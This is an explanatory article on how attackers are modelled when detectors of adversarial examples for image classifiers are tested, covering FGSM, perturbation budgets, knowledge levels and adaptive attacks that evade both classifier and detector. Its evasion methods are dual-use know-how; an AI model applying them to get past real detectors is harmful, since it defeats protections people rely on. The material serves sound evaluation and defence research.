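# What attackers are assumed able to do when detectors of adversarial examples are tested

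## Adversarial examples, detectors and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual example, a photograph looks the same to a person before and after the change, but an image classifier labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which shows several altered photographs that a well-known network labels "ostrich". A detector of adversarial examples is a test, separate from the classifier or built into it, that flags suspect inputs so that the system can reject them. Whether a detector works depends on who is trying to get past it, and researchers call their assumptions about that opponent a threat model.

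### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, x, one for each pixel or, in a colour image, three for each pixel. The network turns the list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, Z(x). A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The predicted label, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the predicted label is "cat".

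The loss measures how wrong the answer is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, ℓ(x, y) = −log F(x)ᵧ, where y is the true label. The loss here is about 0.17 if the picture does show a cat and 2.2 if it shows a dog. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights (the gradient) and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓℓ(x, y). This gradient contains one number for every pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the standard low-compute attack, takes a single step in the direction this gradient gives.

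Most of the experiments use three collections of images:

- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, 32 × 32 pixels each.
- ImageNet: more than a million larger photographs, which researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why tiny changes to an input can matter, using only a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With n input values and weights of average size m, an attacker can change the total by ε·m·n by raising each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering each value that has a negative weight by ε. The effect grows with n, even though the change to each value stays small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so shifting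 each by 3% of the brightness range changes the total about as much as moving 92 values across the full range.

The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on MNIST and found changes to the training images that reduced its accuracy on them to zero. These changes had an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. When the images were instead altered with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, the same network was wrong only 5% of the time.

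An untargeted attack succeeds if the attacker finds an input x′ close to x that gets any wrong label, so that C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if x′ gets one particular wrong label t, so that C(x′) = t. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) note in their survey of detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, that targeted attacks need larger changes and succeed less often. Success rates for the two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable.

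### How large a change is

"Close to x" needs a number. Write δ = x′ − x for the change. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)  and  ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

The L2 distance is Euclidean length, which adds up the changes over the whole image. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use.

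A common budget for colour images is ε = 8/255 in L∞. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight of the original steps, or about 3% of the range. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 3, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 0 to 11, since no value can fall below zero. The attacker may change every other pixel by as much at the same time.

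On CIFAR-10 images, an L2 budget of 3.0 allows every change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, and many others, such as large changes to a few pixels. If all 3,072 values of an image move by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 under both budgets, with attacks designed to evade it. Of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier, 57% also got past the detector under the L∞ budget, and 96% under the L2 budget. The L∞ result clearly did not carry over to L2, but the budget does not explain the whole gap, because the attack algorithm also differed and the detector had trained only on L∞ attacks.

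Neither distance directly measures whether an image looks unchanged to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the brightness range, and could justify it because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people still read them easily. A change that large would be conspicuous on a photograph. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker too. However, withstanding those small changes proves little about how a model would fare against a freer attacker.

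### Why researchers turned to detection

The obvious remedy is a classifier that labels adversarial examples correctly. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and train the network on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST and cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4% on the examples it misclassified after this training.

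*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that adversarial training has held up better than most defences, but takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also says the field has a history of publishing defences that look good against weak attackers and then fail against stronger ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) explains that researchers turned to detecting and rejecting adversarial examples because nobody had managed to classify them correctly.

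Detecting adversarial examples seems easier than classifying them correctly, because a detector only has to give a yes-or-no answer and doesn't require changing an accurate classifier. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's system, the classifier labels 93.0% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The second network, which they hardened against attacks and use as the detector, labels 85.7% correctly. The system takes its labels from the classifier, so it avoids that loss of accuracy, but it rejects about 5.6% of clean images.

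Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and defeated all of them. Citing later work, Vassilev and colleagues say that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as building a robust classifier.

### Where a detector can sit

Nearly all detectors compute a score s(x) and flag the input if the score reaches a threshold τ. They differ in how they compute the score.

The most direct approach is to train a second network. Carlini and Wagner describe one by Gong and colleagues that learns to separate clean images from adversarial ones, and a variant by Grosse and colleagues that adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a complete classifier as the second network. Its score is 1 minus the probability it assigns to the label the first classifier chose, so a high score makes an input suspicious.

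Other detectors use the classifier's hidden activations, the intermediate values it computes before producing an answer. Metzen and colleagues attached a small detection network to the inner layers of a classifier. Feinman and colleagues flagged inputs whose activations in the last hidden layer lie far from those of training images with the same label. *GraphRectify* (2026) is a method for transferring a detector built around one network's activations to another network.

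A statistical test can detect adversarial examples from the inputs alone, without using the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel broke images down into principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most, and found that adversarial examples put unusual weight on the minor ones. Grosse and colleagues compared whole sets of images, testing whether two sets plausibly came from the same distribution. *USAD* (2026) is another detector that works on sets. A test on sets can warn an operator that a batch is suspect, but it doesn't identify the image responsible.

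Other detectors alter the input slightly, for example by blurring it or reducing its colour depth, and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) lists feature squeezing, the best-known method of this kind, among the standard approaches. A related check leaves the image alone and switches off random parts of the network over about thirty runs, flagging the input if the predictions vary too much. Checks that alter the input assume that adversarial changes are fragile and that an ordinary transformation will disrupt them, an assumption *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) makes explicit. An attacker who knows which transformation to expect has a strong incentive to make changes that withstand it.

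Finally, a detector can keep a record of past queries. An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier has to probe it, and some attacks send tens of thousands of nearly identical images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes an earlier system, Blacklight, which reduces each query to a set of short fingerprints and flags a query that shares too many of them with previous ones. Innocent queries can also be nearly identical, as successive frames from a security camera are. The record doesn't help if the attacker has a copy of the classifier, prepares the adversarial example offline and submits it once.

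Aldahdooh and colleagues sort detectors first by a different criterion, whether the developers used adversarial examples to build them. This matters for testing because a detector trained on the output of one attack may have learned patterns specific to that attack and little about adversarial examples in general.

### Two conditions at once

Without a detector, the attacker has to fool the classifier and stay within the budget. With one, a single input x′ within the budget must meet two conditions:

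C(x′) ≠ y  and  s(x′) < τ

(For a targeted attack, C(x′) = t replaces the first condition.) Either condition is easy to meet alone. An untouched image will normally pass the detector, and a standard attack will normally fool an undefended classifier. Any protection the detector adds comes from the difficulty of meeting both conditions with the same image, and an evaluation can measure that difficulty only if the attacker tries to meet both.

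The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector correctly flags; evaluators normally count only those that fool the classifier. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold τ raises both rates. The AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, summarises all thresholds in one number, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A detector can have a respectable AUC and still miss most adversarial examples at low false positive rates. Under the L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, the detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far has an AUC of 0.79 but catches only 39% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%, and 22% at 1%.

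### The four parts of a threat model

The claim that a detector stops adversarial examples can be tested only if it comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed able to do. An attacker allowed to replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would defeat any system, while one who may change nothing would defeat none. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a matter of scientific method, because without a threat model, claims for a defence tend to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

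Threat models usually specify an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, a division that goes back at least to *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013). Capability covers both how much the attacker may alter the input and how much effort the attacker can spend. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) separates these two, which gives four parts.

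The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label or one particular label. Sometimes only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. Someone who writes malware wants the classifier to label it harmless, and gains nothing when a harmless program is labeled malicious. Biggio and colleagues add that a sensible attacker will want the classifier to make the error with high confidence, because if an input only just crosses the decision threshold, a small adjustment of the threshold undoes the error.

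Tests assume anything from an attacker who does not know that a detector exists to one who knows all the parameters of both the classifier and the detector.

For images, the permitted change is defined by a distance measure and a maximum distance, but other fields need other rules. Someone disguising a malicious PDF file can add content to it but cannot feasibly remove any, and a spammer can alter only so many words before the message stops making sense. Critics must also keep to the stated limit when they test a defence. If developers claim that a defence holds for L2 changes up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a break only if it stays below 1.5.

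Resources are the attacker's computing time, queries to the system and skill. Papers state this part of the threat model least often, and there is an argument for setting no limit on it. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends whatever time the best attack requires, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) rejects the idea that a defence is more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Any actual test has to limit the attack, though. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's test, 57% of adversarial examples got past the detector, but their L∞ attack ran for 80 gradient steps, so an attacker with more time or skill might exceed that figure.

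## What the attacker is assumed to know

An attacker may know more about a classifier than about its detector, or the reverse. They may have every parameter of the classifier but not know that a detector is running, or they may know how both work but have the parameters of only one. Carlini and Wagner reduce the possibilities to three kinds of attacker, and Aldahdooh and colleagues use the same three names in their survey.

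### Three levels of knowledge

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its developers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and uses them to evade both at once.

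If the detector is a separate model, all three attackers have full access to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner do this to measure what the detector adds. An attacker who knew little about the classifier might fail to fool it, and the detector would wrongly get credit for that failure. Sometimes one network both classifies and detects, as in the design by Grosse and colleagues that adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker then can't have access to the classifier without the detector, so Carlini and Wagner withhold both, and compare the result with an attack on the unprotected classifier under the same limits on knowledge.

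They credit the scheme to Biggio and colleagues, who in fact defined only two levels, perfect and limited knowledge, and had no separate detector. The classifier in their work is itself the guard. It computes a score g(x), which is negative for legitimate inputs and positive for malicious ones, and an attacker who starts from a malicious input x⁰ looks for the lowest score within reach:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

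Here d is a measure of distance and d_max is the perturbation budget. An attacker with perfect knowledge solves this problem directly. One with limited knowledge knows the type of classifier and how it turns a file or an email into numbers, but not the trained model or its training data. This attacker collects similar data, for example by recording network traffic, trains a substitute classifier on it and minimises the substitute's score, ĝ(x), instead. If the attacker can query the real classifier, its outputs can be used as the training labels. The scheme doesn't include zero knowledge, because anyone trying to get past a spam filter knows that it exists. Zero knowledge became a meaningful assumption only once the system had a second part that the attacker might not know about.

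Biggio and colleagues also gave their attacker a precaution that Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker does not take. A substitute classifier is unreliable in regions where it has seen few examples, so they added a term that pulls the attack towards known legitimate inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how near x must be to count as close, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives this term. The attacker needs only a collection of ordinary inputs to use the term, which would probably help against many detectors that look for unusual inputs. A standard zero-knowledge test therefore assumes an attacker who is unaware of the detector and also makes no general effort to make inputs look ordinary.

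### The order of the tests

Carlini and Wagner begin with the zero-knowledge attacker, using a strong iterative attack on the classifier alone. A detector that fails here will fail the other tests too, because better-informed attackers can always ignore what they know and run the same attack. Write S for the highest success rate that each attacker could reach within the same budget, counting only inputs that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Then

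S(zero) ≤ S(limited) ≤ S(perfect)

If the zero-knowledge attack has a high success rate, the limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attacks have rates at least as high, and there is little point in testing further. If the perfect-knowledge attack has a low success rate, the other two do as well, and the detector doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. The limited-knowledge test is informative only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds.

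On MNIST, the detector of Grosse and colleagues stops almost all attacks made without regard to it but fails against an attacker with full access to its parameters. Carlini and Wagner trained it on adversarial examples from their own attack, and it then flagged 98.5% of new ones made without regard to it. It also classified half of the remaining 1.5% correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded. When they attacked the protected network directly, with full access to its parameters, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. A limited-knowledge attacker could therefore succeed anywhere from almost never to almost always, and only an experiment can determine how often. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 70% of the zero-knowledge attacks but wrongly flagged 40% of clean images, which Carlini and Wagner count as a failure in its own right.

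The inequality holds for the best attack available to each attacker, but researchers can only measure the attacks they run. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious way of attacking a detector often made it look far more robust than it was. A successful perfect-knowledge attack therefore proves that a detector can be evaded, but an attack may fail only because it was badly built. In that case, researchers can't conclude that a limited-knowledge attacker would also fail, since that attacker might find a better attack.

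### Two meanings of "white-box"

Many papers describe the attacker as "white-box" or "black-box", meaning with or without access to a model's internals. These terms work well enough for a single model, but they become ambiguous when the system also has a detector, because a writer can call an attack white-box when the attacker has the classifier's parameters but doesn't know the detector exists.

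In *RAID*, Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) present a detector that records the activations of selected neurons in the classifier and trains a second, much simpler classifier to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones. They say they adopt the stronger, white-box threat model, which they define as perfect knowledge of the neural network. They divide white-box attackers into static ones, who are unaware of any detector, and adaptive ones, who also know the detector's internal parameters. These correspond to Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers, so "white-box" here covers both ends of their scale.

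Eniser and colleagues say they tested RAID only on static attackers. The six attacks they used, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all target the classifier. They note that no adaptive attack is available off the shelf, since each detector needs its own. For adaptive attackers they offer an extended version, P-RAID, which trains a pool of detectors on different sets of neurons and picks one at random for each input. They argue that tailoring an attack to the whole pool is infeasible, but they report no attack that tests this. A reader who saw only the words "white-box" and the detection rates could easily think that adaptive attacks had been tested.

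Aldahdooh and colleagues avoid the problem by using two scales. They describe knowledge of the classifier as white-, gray- or black-box, and knowledge of the detector as zero, limited or perfect. This gives nine combinations, including an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) point out in *When Not to Classify* that Carlini and Wagner's "zero-knowledge" attacker is of this kind.

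Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in their survey *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, reserve "white box" for attackers who know the classifier and any defence on top of it. They call an attack "black box" if the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) also defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the machine-learning system. It includes adaptive attacks, in which the evaluator explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defences. In this taxonomy, black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what they can learn from queries, and gray-box attacks cover everything in between.

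The same attacker, one who has the whole classifier and knows nothing of the detector, thus goes by several names:

| Source | Name for this attacker |
|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Zero-knowledge |
| Eniser and colleagues | White-box, static |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | White-box for the classifier, zero-knowledge for the detector |
| Miller and colleagues | Black-box, or in full: white-box for the classifier, black-box for the detector |
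| NIST | Gray-box, if the detector counts as part of the system |

NIST separates what attackers know from what they can do. The 2025 edition lists six capabilities: control of the training data, model, test data and source code; the ability to query the model; and a limit on whether the attacker can choose the labels of training examples. Making an adversarial example requires control of the test data, and a black-box attacker also needs to be able to query the model. The two categories interact, because an attacker who cannot alter the source code or parameters may still be able to read them, which is enough for a white-box attack.

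Vassilev and colleagues released a public draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026. It again sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by the type of machine learning and the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place. Its subject has shifted, though, and NIST (2026) describes it as focused on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that carry out actions. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026. The draft still has no separate scale for how much the attacker knows about a detector, so authors who use NIST's categories still have to say which model they mean.

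### Should the attacker know about the detector?

Carlini and Wagner argue that developers must show an attacker who is aware of the defence cannot evade it. Miller and colleagues consider this requirement too strict. They would test a detector against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector, the weakest of Carlini and Wagner's three attackers.

Part of Miller and colleagues' case is that an attacker can learn about a classifier from outside but may have no comparable way to learn about a detector. The best type of model for a task is often common knowledge, someone with good data can train a similar one, and enough queries will reveal most of the rest. Detectors come in many kinds, none of them standard, and the system needn't reveal what its detector decided. Miller and colleagues conclude that full knowledge of a detector would have to come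 from a well-placed insider. Organisations have other protections against insiders, such as restricting who can see the design and watching for suspicious behaviour by staff, and a fair test of the insider case would include those protections too.

Miller and colleagues also doubt that any detector could meet the stricter standard, under which the attacker knows everything, down to the detector's threshold, while the defender knows nothing about the attacker. Carlini and Wagner don't mention false positives in their requirement, although a detector can catch every attack by flagging every input. Miller and colleagues take the requirement to mean near-perfect detection at an acceptable false positive rate, and suspect that this may be theoretically impossible.

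The detector they favour, ADA, comes from the earlier paper by Miller, Wang and Kesidis. It models the activations that clean images produce in the deeper layers of the classifier and flags images that don't fit. When the attacker ignored ADA, at most about 13% of the Carlini–Wagner attack images on CIFAR-10 both fooled the classifier and went undetected. With an attack built on full knowledge of ADA, the figure peaked at about 25%. Miller and colleagues accept that ADA does not defeat this attacker, but say that it makes each success take more work. The increase from 13% to 25% is much smaller than the one Carlini and Wagner found for Grosse's detector, which is encouraging, but a better attack than the one tested could exceed 25%.

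The usual reply is Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, so long as the key stays secret. An army can replace a stolen key much more quickly than a cipher that relied on a secret design. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning in their guide to evaluating robustness, saying that developers cannot expect to keep a defence algorithm secret.

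Miller and colleagues grant that security by obscurity is unreliable and that an attacker may well know the classifier completely, but they make an exception for the detector. That exception is hard to defend for a published detector. Eniser and colleagues released the code for RAID, and anyone can read how ADA works. A company can keep its choice of detector secret, but this protects it less as the detector becomes popular, because an attacker would prepare for widely used methods first.

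The claim that attackers can't query a detector has a weakness that Miller and colleagues partly recognize. They advise against answering "don't know" when the detector flags an input, because that answer would let an attacker probe the detector. Yet they also recommend acting on a detection, such as by demanding further authentication or having a self-driving car slow down, pull over and stop. Anyone watching the car would learn what the detector had decided. A detector is harder to probe if its output has no visible effect, but in many settings it is also less useful.

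Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system's design is public and its key is secret. If the detector's trained parameters are the key, this describes the limited-knowledge attacker, so the principle does not straightforwardly require the perfect-knowledge test. However, parameters make a poor key, because an adversarial example made to evade a substitute detector may also evade the real one, whereas a wrong key is useless against a good cipher. Miller and colleagues write that nobody has shown a high rate of such transfer between detectors. Carlini and Wagner had already reported breaking detectors this way without knowing the detectors' parameters, though their attacker did know which type of detector to copy.

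A random choice made afresh for each input is closer to a real key, because even an insider cannot predict it. Miller and colleagues propose choosing at random among several detectors, much as P-RAID does. The attacker then has to beat only the detector that is drawn. If an altered image gets past a quarter of the pool, it has a 25% chance of getting through on each submission, and a 94% chance of getting through at least once in ten submissions with independent draws. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could submit several images, but reply that this takes more effort. Whether that is enough depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. It might be enough at a door that locks after two refusals, but not on a website that accepts unlimited uploads.

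The perfect-knowledge test is justified even if real attackers don't know everything. NIST says the purpose of studying white-box attacks is to test systems against worst-case adversaries and evaluate possible defences. A detector that fails such a test may still be useful, but its developers then know that it relies on secrecy and can say what has to stay secret. They can't learn this from a zero-knowledge result alone. The standard that Miller and colleagues propose is a reasonable way to estimate how a detector would do against attackers who haven't heard of it, but a poor basis for calling it secure.

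### The true label and the small change

Attack algorithms usually also assume that the attacker knows the image's true label. Miller and colleagues point out that whether this is realistic depends on how the attacker reaches the classifier. Attackers who supply the image themselves can pick one whose label they know, alter it and send it in. Others intercept an image on its way from an honest sender, and if the attack is automated, the attacker has no sure way of knowing what the image shows. The attacker can force the classifier to change its answer, but if the original answer was wrong, the change may correct it. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the survey's experiments mislabels about 10.5% of clean test images, but the experiments leave this problem out by starting only from images the classifier labeled correctly.

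The other standard assumption is that the change must be small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies such a rule for attackers as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a situation that fits it, preferably from the real world. They would accept a rough outline of the system rather than complete knowledge of it, but they regard an honest attempt as the bare minimum.

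The usual rules for images do not easily pass this test. An attacker who intercepts someone else's picture has a reason to keep the change small, since the sender or recipient might notice a large one, but may not know the true label. An attacker who supplies the picture knows the label but has much less reason to stay close to an original, because nobody else has seen it. Miller, Wang and Kesidis mention a person who subtly alters a road sign, who would both know the label and have a reason to keep the change small. But even this case only loosely matches the experiments, because a sticker changes a small patch of the sign by far more than an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

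Early papers argued that changes should be small so that people would not notice them. Miller and colleagues reply that in many systems people rarely or never look at the inputs. They argue instead that the detector limits the size of the change. Larger changes fool the classifier more often but are easier for a good detector to spot, so as changes grow, the share of attacks that fool the classifier and evade the detector rises to a peak and then falls. The 13% for ADA was one such peak. However, this argument is hard to reconcile with the attacker they want evaluators to assume, because someone who keeps a change small to evade a detector must at least suspect that there is one.

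## One-step gradient attacks as a cheap baseline

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the classifier's loss once and moves every pixel value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In its standard form it uses no information about any detector, so it is a weak zero-knowledge attack. Researchers still use it because it takes very little computation.

### Deriving the step

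Suppose an attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss most, with no value moving by more than ε. Close to the original image, the loss is roughly linear:

ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ,  where g = ∇ₓℓ(x, y)

Each term of the sum involves only one value of the image, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if it is negative, δᵢ = −ε. Together these choices give the FGSM formula:

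x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y))

The change to each pixel depends only on the sign of the gradient at that pixel, not its size. Programs then clip any value outside the range from 0 to 1.

For example, a linear classifier might compute a score from the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with positive scores meaning "3" and negative scores meaning "7". If its weights have an average absolute value of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, FGSM can move the score by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. The score of an image of a 3 could then drop from 4 to −3.84, and the probability that it is a 3, computed with a logistic function, would fall from 98% to about 2%. If every weight has size 0.1 and each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically changes by only about 0.28.

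No attack within the same L∞ budget does better against a linear classifier than the one-step gradient sign attack. Goodfellow and colleagues point this out for logistic regression, and the attack raised the error rate of their classifier of 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

For a deep network the formula is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the step gets longer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a targeted version of the step. It lowers the loss for the label the network considers least likely, t:

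x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓℓ(x, t))

Accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% at ε = 2/255. At ε = 16/255, eight times as far, it was still 29.5%. If the loss were linear, the longer step would have lowered accuracy much more. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption directly and finds that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM often works, but that is poor evidence that its linear approximation is accurate.

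### What it was for and what it costs

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a fast way to generate adversarial examples for training. Szegedy's group had already tried training on them, but their method solved a slow optimisation problem for each image, so repeating it throughout training was impractical. FGSM was fast enough to generate new examples against the current network at every step. Training on these examples was partly meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and the error rate on clean MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, then to an average of 0.78% with a larger network.

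They also used the attack to support their view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their error rates were high for such a crude method:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
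| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet with ordinary FGSM, while an iterative attack aimed at the least likely label fooled the network more than 99% of the time.

FGSM needs one forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. An attack with more steps repeats both passes at each step. If the two passes together take a millisecond per image, attacking the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes 10 seconds with FGSM, 100 seconds with 10 steps, and about 2 hours 47 minutes with 1,000.

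Three hours of computing is not long for testing one finished detector, so computing time is a poor reason to stop at FGSM there. FGSM's speed matters more in adversarial training, where developers have to attack the training images repeatedly. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, cite 80 hours for training a robust CIFAR-10 classifier with an iterative attack, and a few minutes for a later method that combined a version of FGSM with other shortcuts.

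### Why the images are easy to detect

FGSM moves every value with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, apart from clipping. The change therefore has almost the greatest L2 length that the L∞ budget allows, about 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255. Carlini and Wagner used an iterative attack that searches for the shortest change that works. On an unprotected CIFAR-10 network, its changes had an average length of 0.169, about a tenth of the FGSM length, even though the attack had to produce a specific wrong label.

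FGSM also takes its full step even when a shorter one would change the label. In the linear example, an image with a score of 4 crosses the boundary at ε = 0.051, and an attack with ε = 0.1 goes almost twice as far. An attacker could easily correct this by trying shorter steps, each of which takes only one more forward pass because the gradient at the original image stays the same. A test at a fixed ε doesn't do this, so many of the images it gives the detector are altered more than necessary.

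Most of the background in an MNIST image is pure black, with a value of 0. At ε = 0.25, FGSM sets each background pixel with a positive gradient to exactly 0.25, and clipping returns those with a negative gradient to 0. A few lines of code that count pixels with a value of 0.25 would probably catch most of these images.

Photographs have no such uniform background, but FGSM still leaves a fine-grained pattern over the whole picture. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) measures this pattern with a statistic that is roughly the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels divided by the sum of squared pixel values. The test used one photograph of peppers and a budget of 16/255. FGSM changed the classifier's answer from "bell pepper" to "doormat" and raised the statistic to 4.1 to 5.0 times its clean value. A 20-step attack made the classifier answer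 "maraca" with near-total confidence, but raised the statistic to only 1.9 to 2.2 times its clean value. A smooth wave with the same maximum change per pixel left the statistic within 1% of its clean value, so the detector responds to the pattern of the change rather than its size.

One photograph can illustrate why the stronger attack may be harder to notice, though it can't establish a detection rate. FGSM was likewise the easiest to detect of the attacks in the main results of *AEGIS* (2026), a detector for vision sensors.

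### The Honeypot test

The Honeypot detector relies on weaknesses that its developers plant in the classifier. For CIFAR-10, they train the classifier to respond strongly to small squares of pixels. They expect gradient attacks to tend towards changes that have the same effect inside the network. The detector compares an image's activations with those the planted patterns produce, and flags the image if the two are too similar.

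In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) first tried FGSM on this system with ε = 8/255. The classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 6%, but the detector's AUC was 0.994.

Both the accuracy and the AUC are needed to interpret the test. If accuracy had stayed near 87%, the AUC would have described images that mostly didn't fool the classifier. At 6% accuracy, the classifier mislabels nearly all the altered images, which also shows that its gradients give the attacker useful directions. The AUC means that a randomly chosen FGSM image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one 99.4% of the time. So FGSM easily meets the condition C(x′) ≠ y but usually fails the condition s(x′) < τ, which it does not optimize for.

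An AUC this high guarantees that the detector catches at least 88% of the FGSM images at a false positive rate of 5%, but only at least 40% at a rate of 1%. The actual detection rates may be much higher. The AUC also doesn't show that the planted patterns are responsible for the detection, since many other detectors also catch FGSM images easily.

Above all, the two figures don't show how hard it is to fool the classifier and the detector with the same image. When Bryniarski and colleagues used an iterative attack against both, it succeeded almost every time, with the detector's false positive rate at 5%.

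A one-step attack can take a detector into account by using the gradient of ℓ(x, y) − λ·s(x), where s(x) is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evasion. *GraphRectify* uses attacks with this kind of joint objective in its final evaluation. But an attacker who takes only one step cannot adjust if lowering the suspicion score has also restored the right label.

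### Label leaking

FGSM can also fail by making a classifier more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. After Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM images, it correctly labeled 76.6% of clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of new FGSM images, for perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

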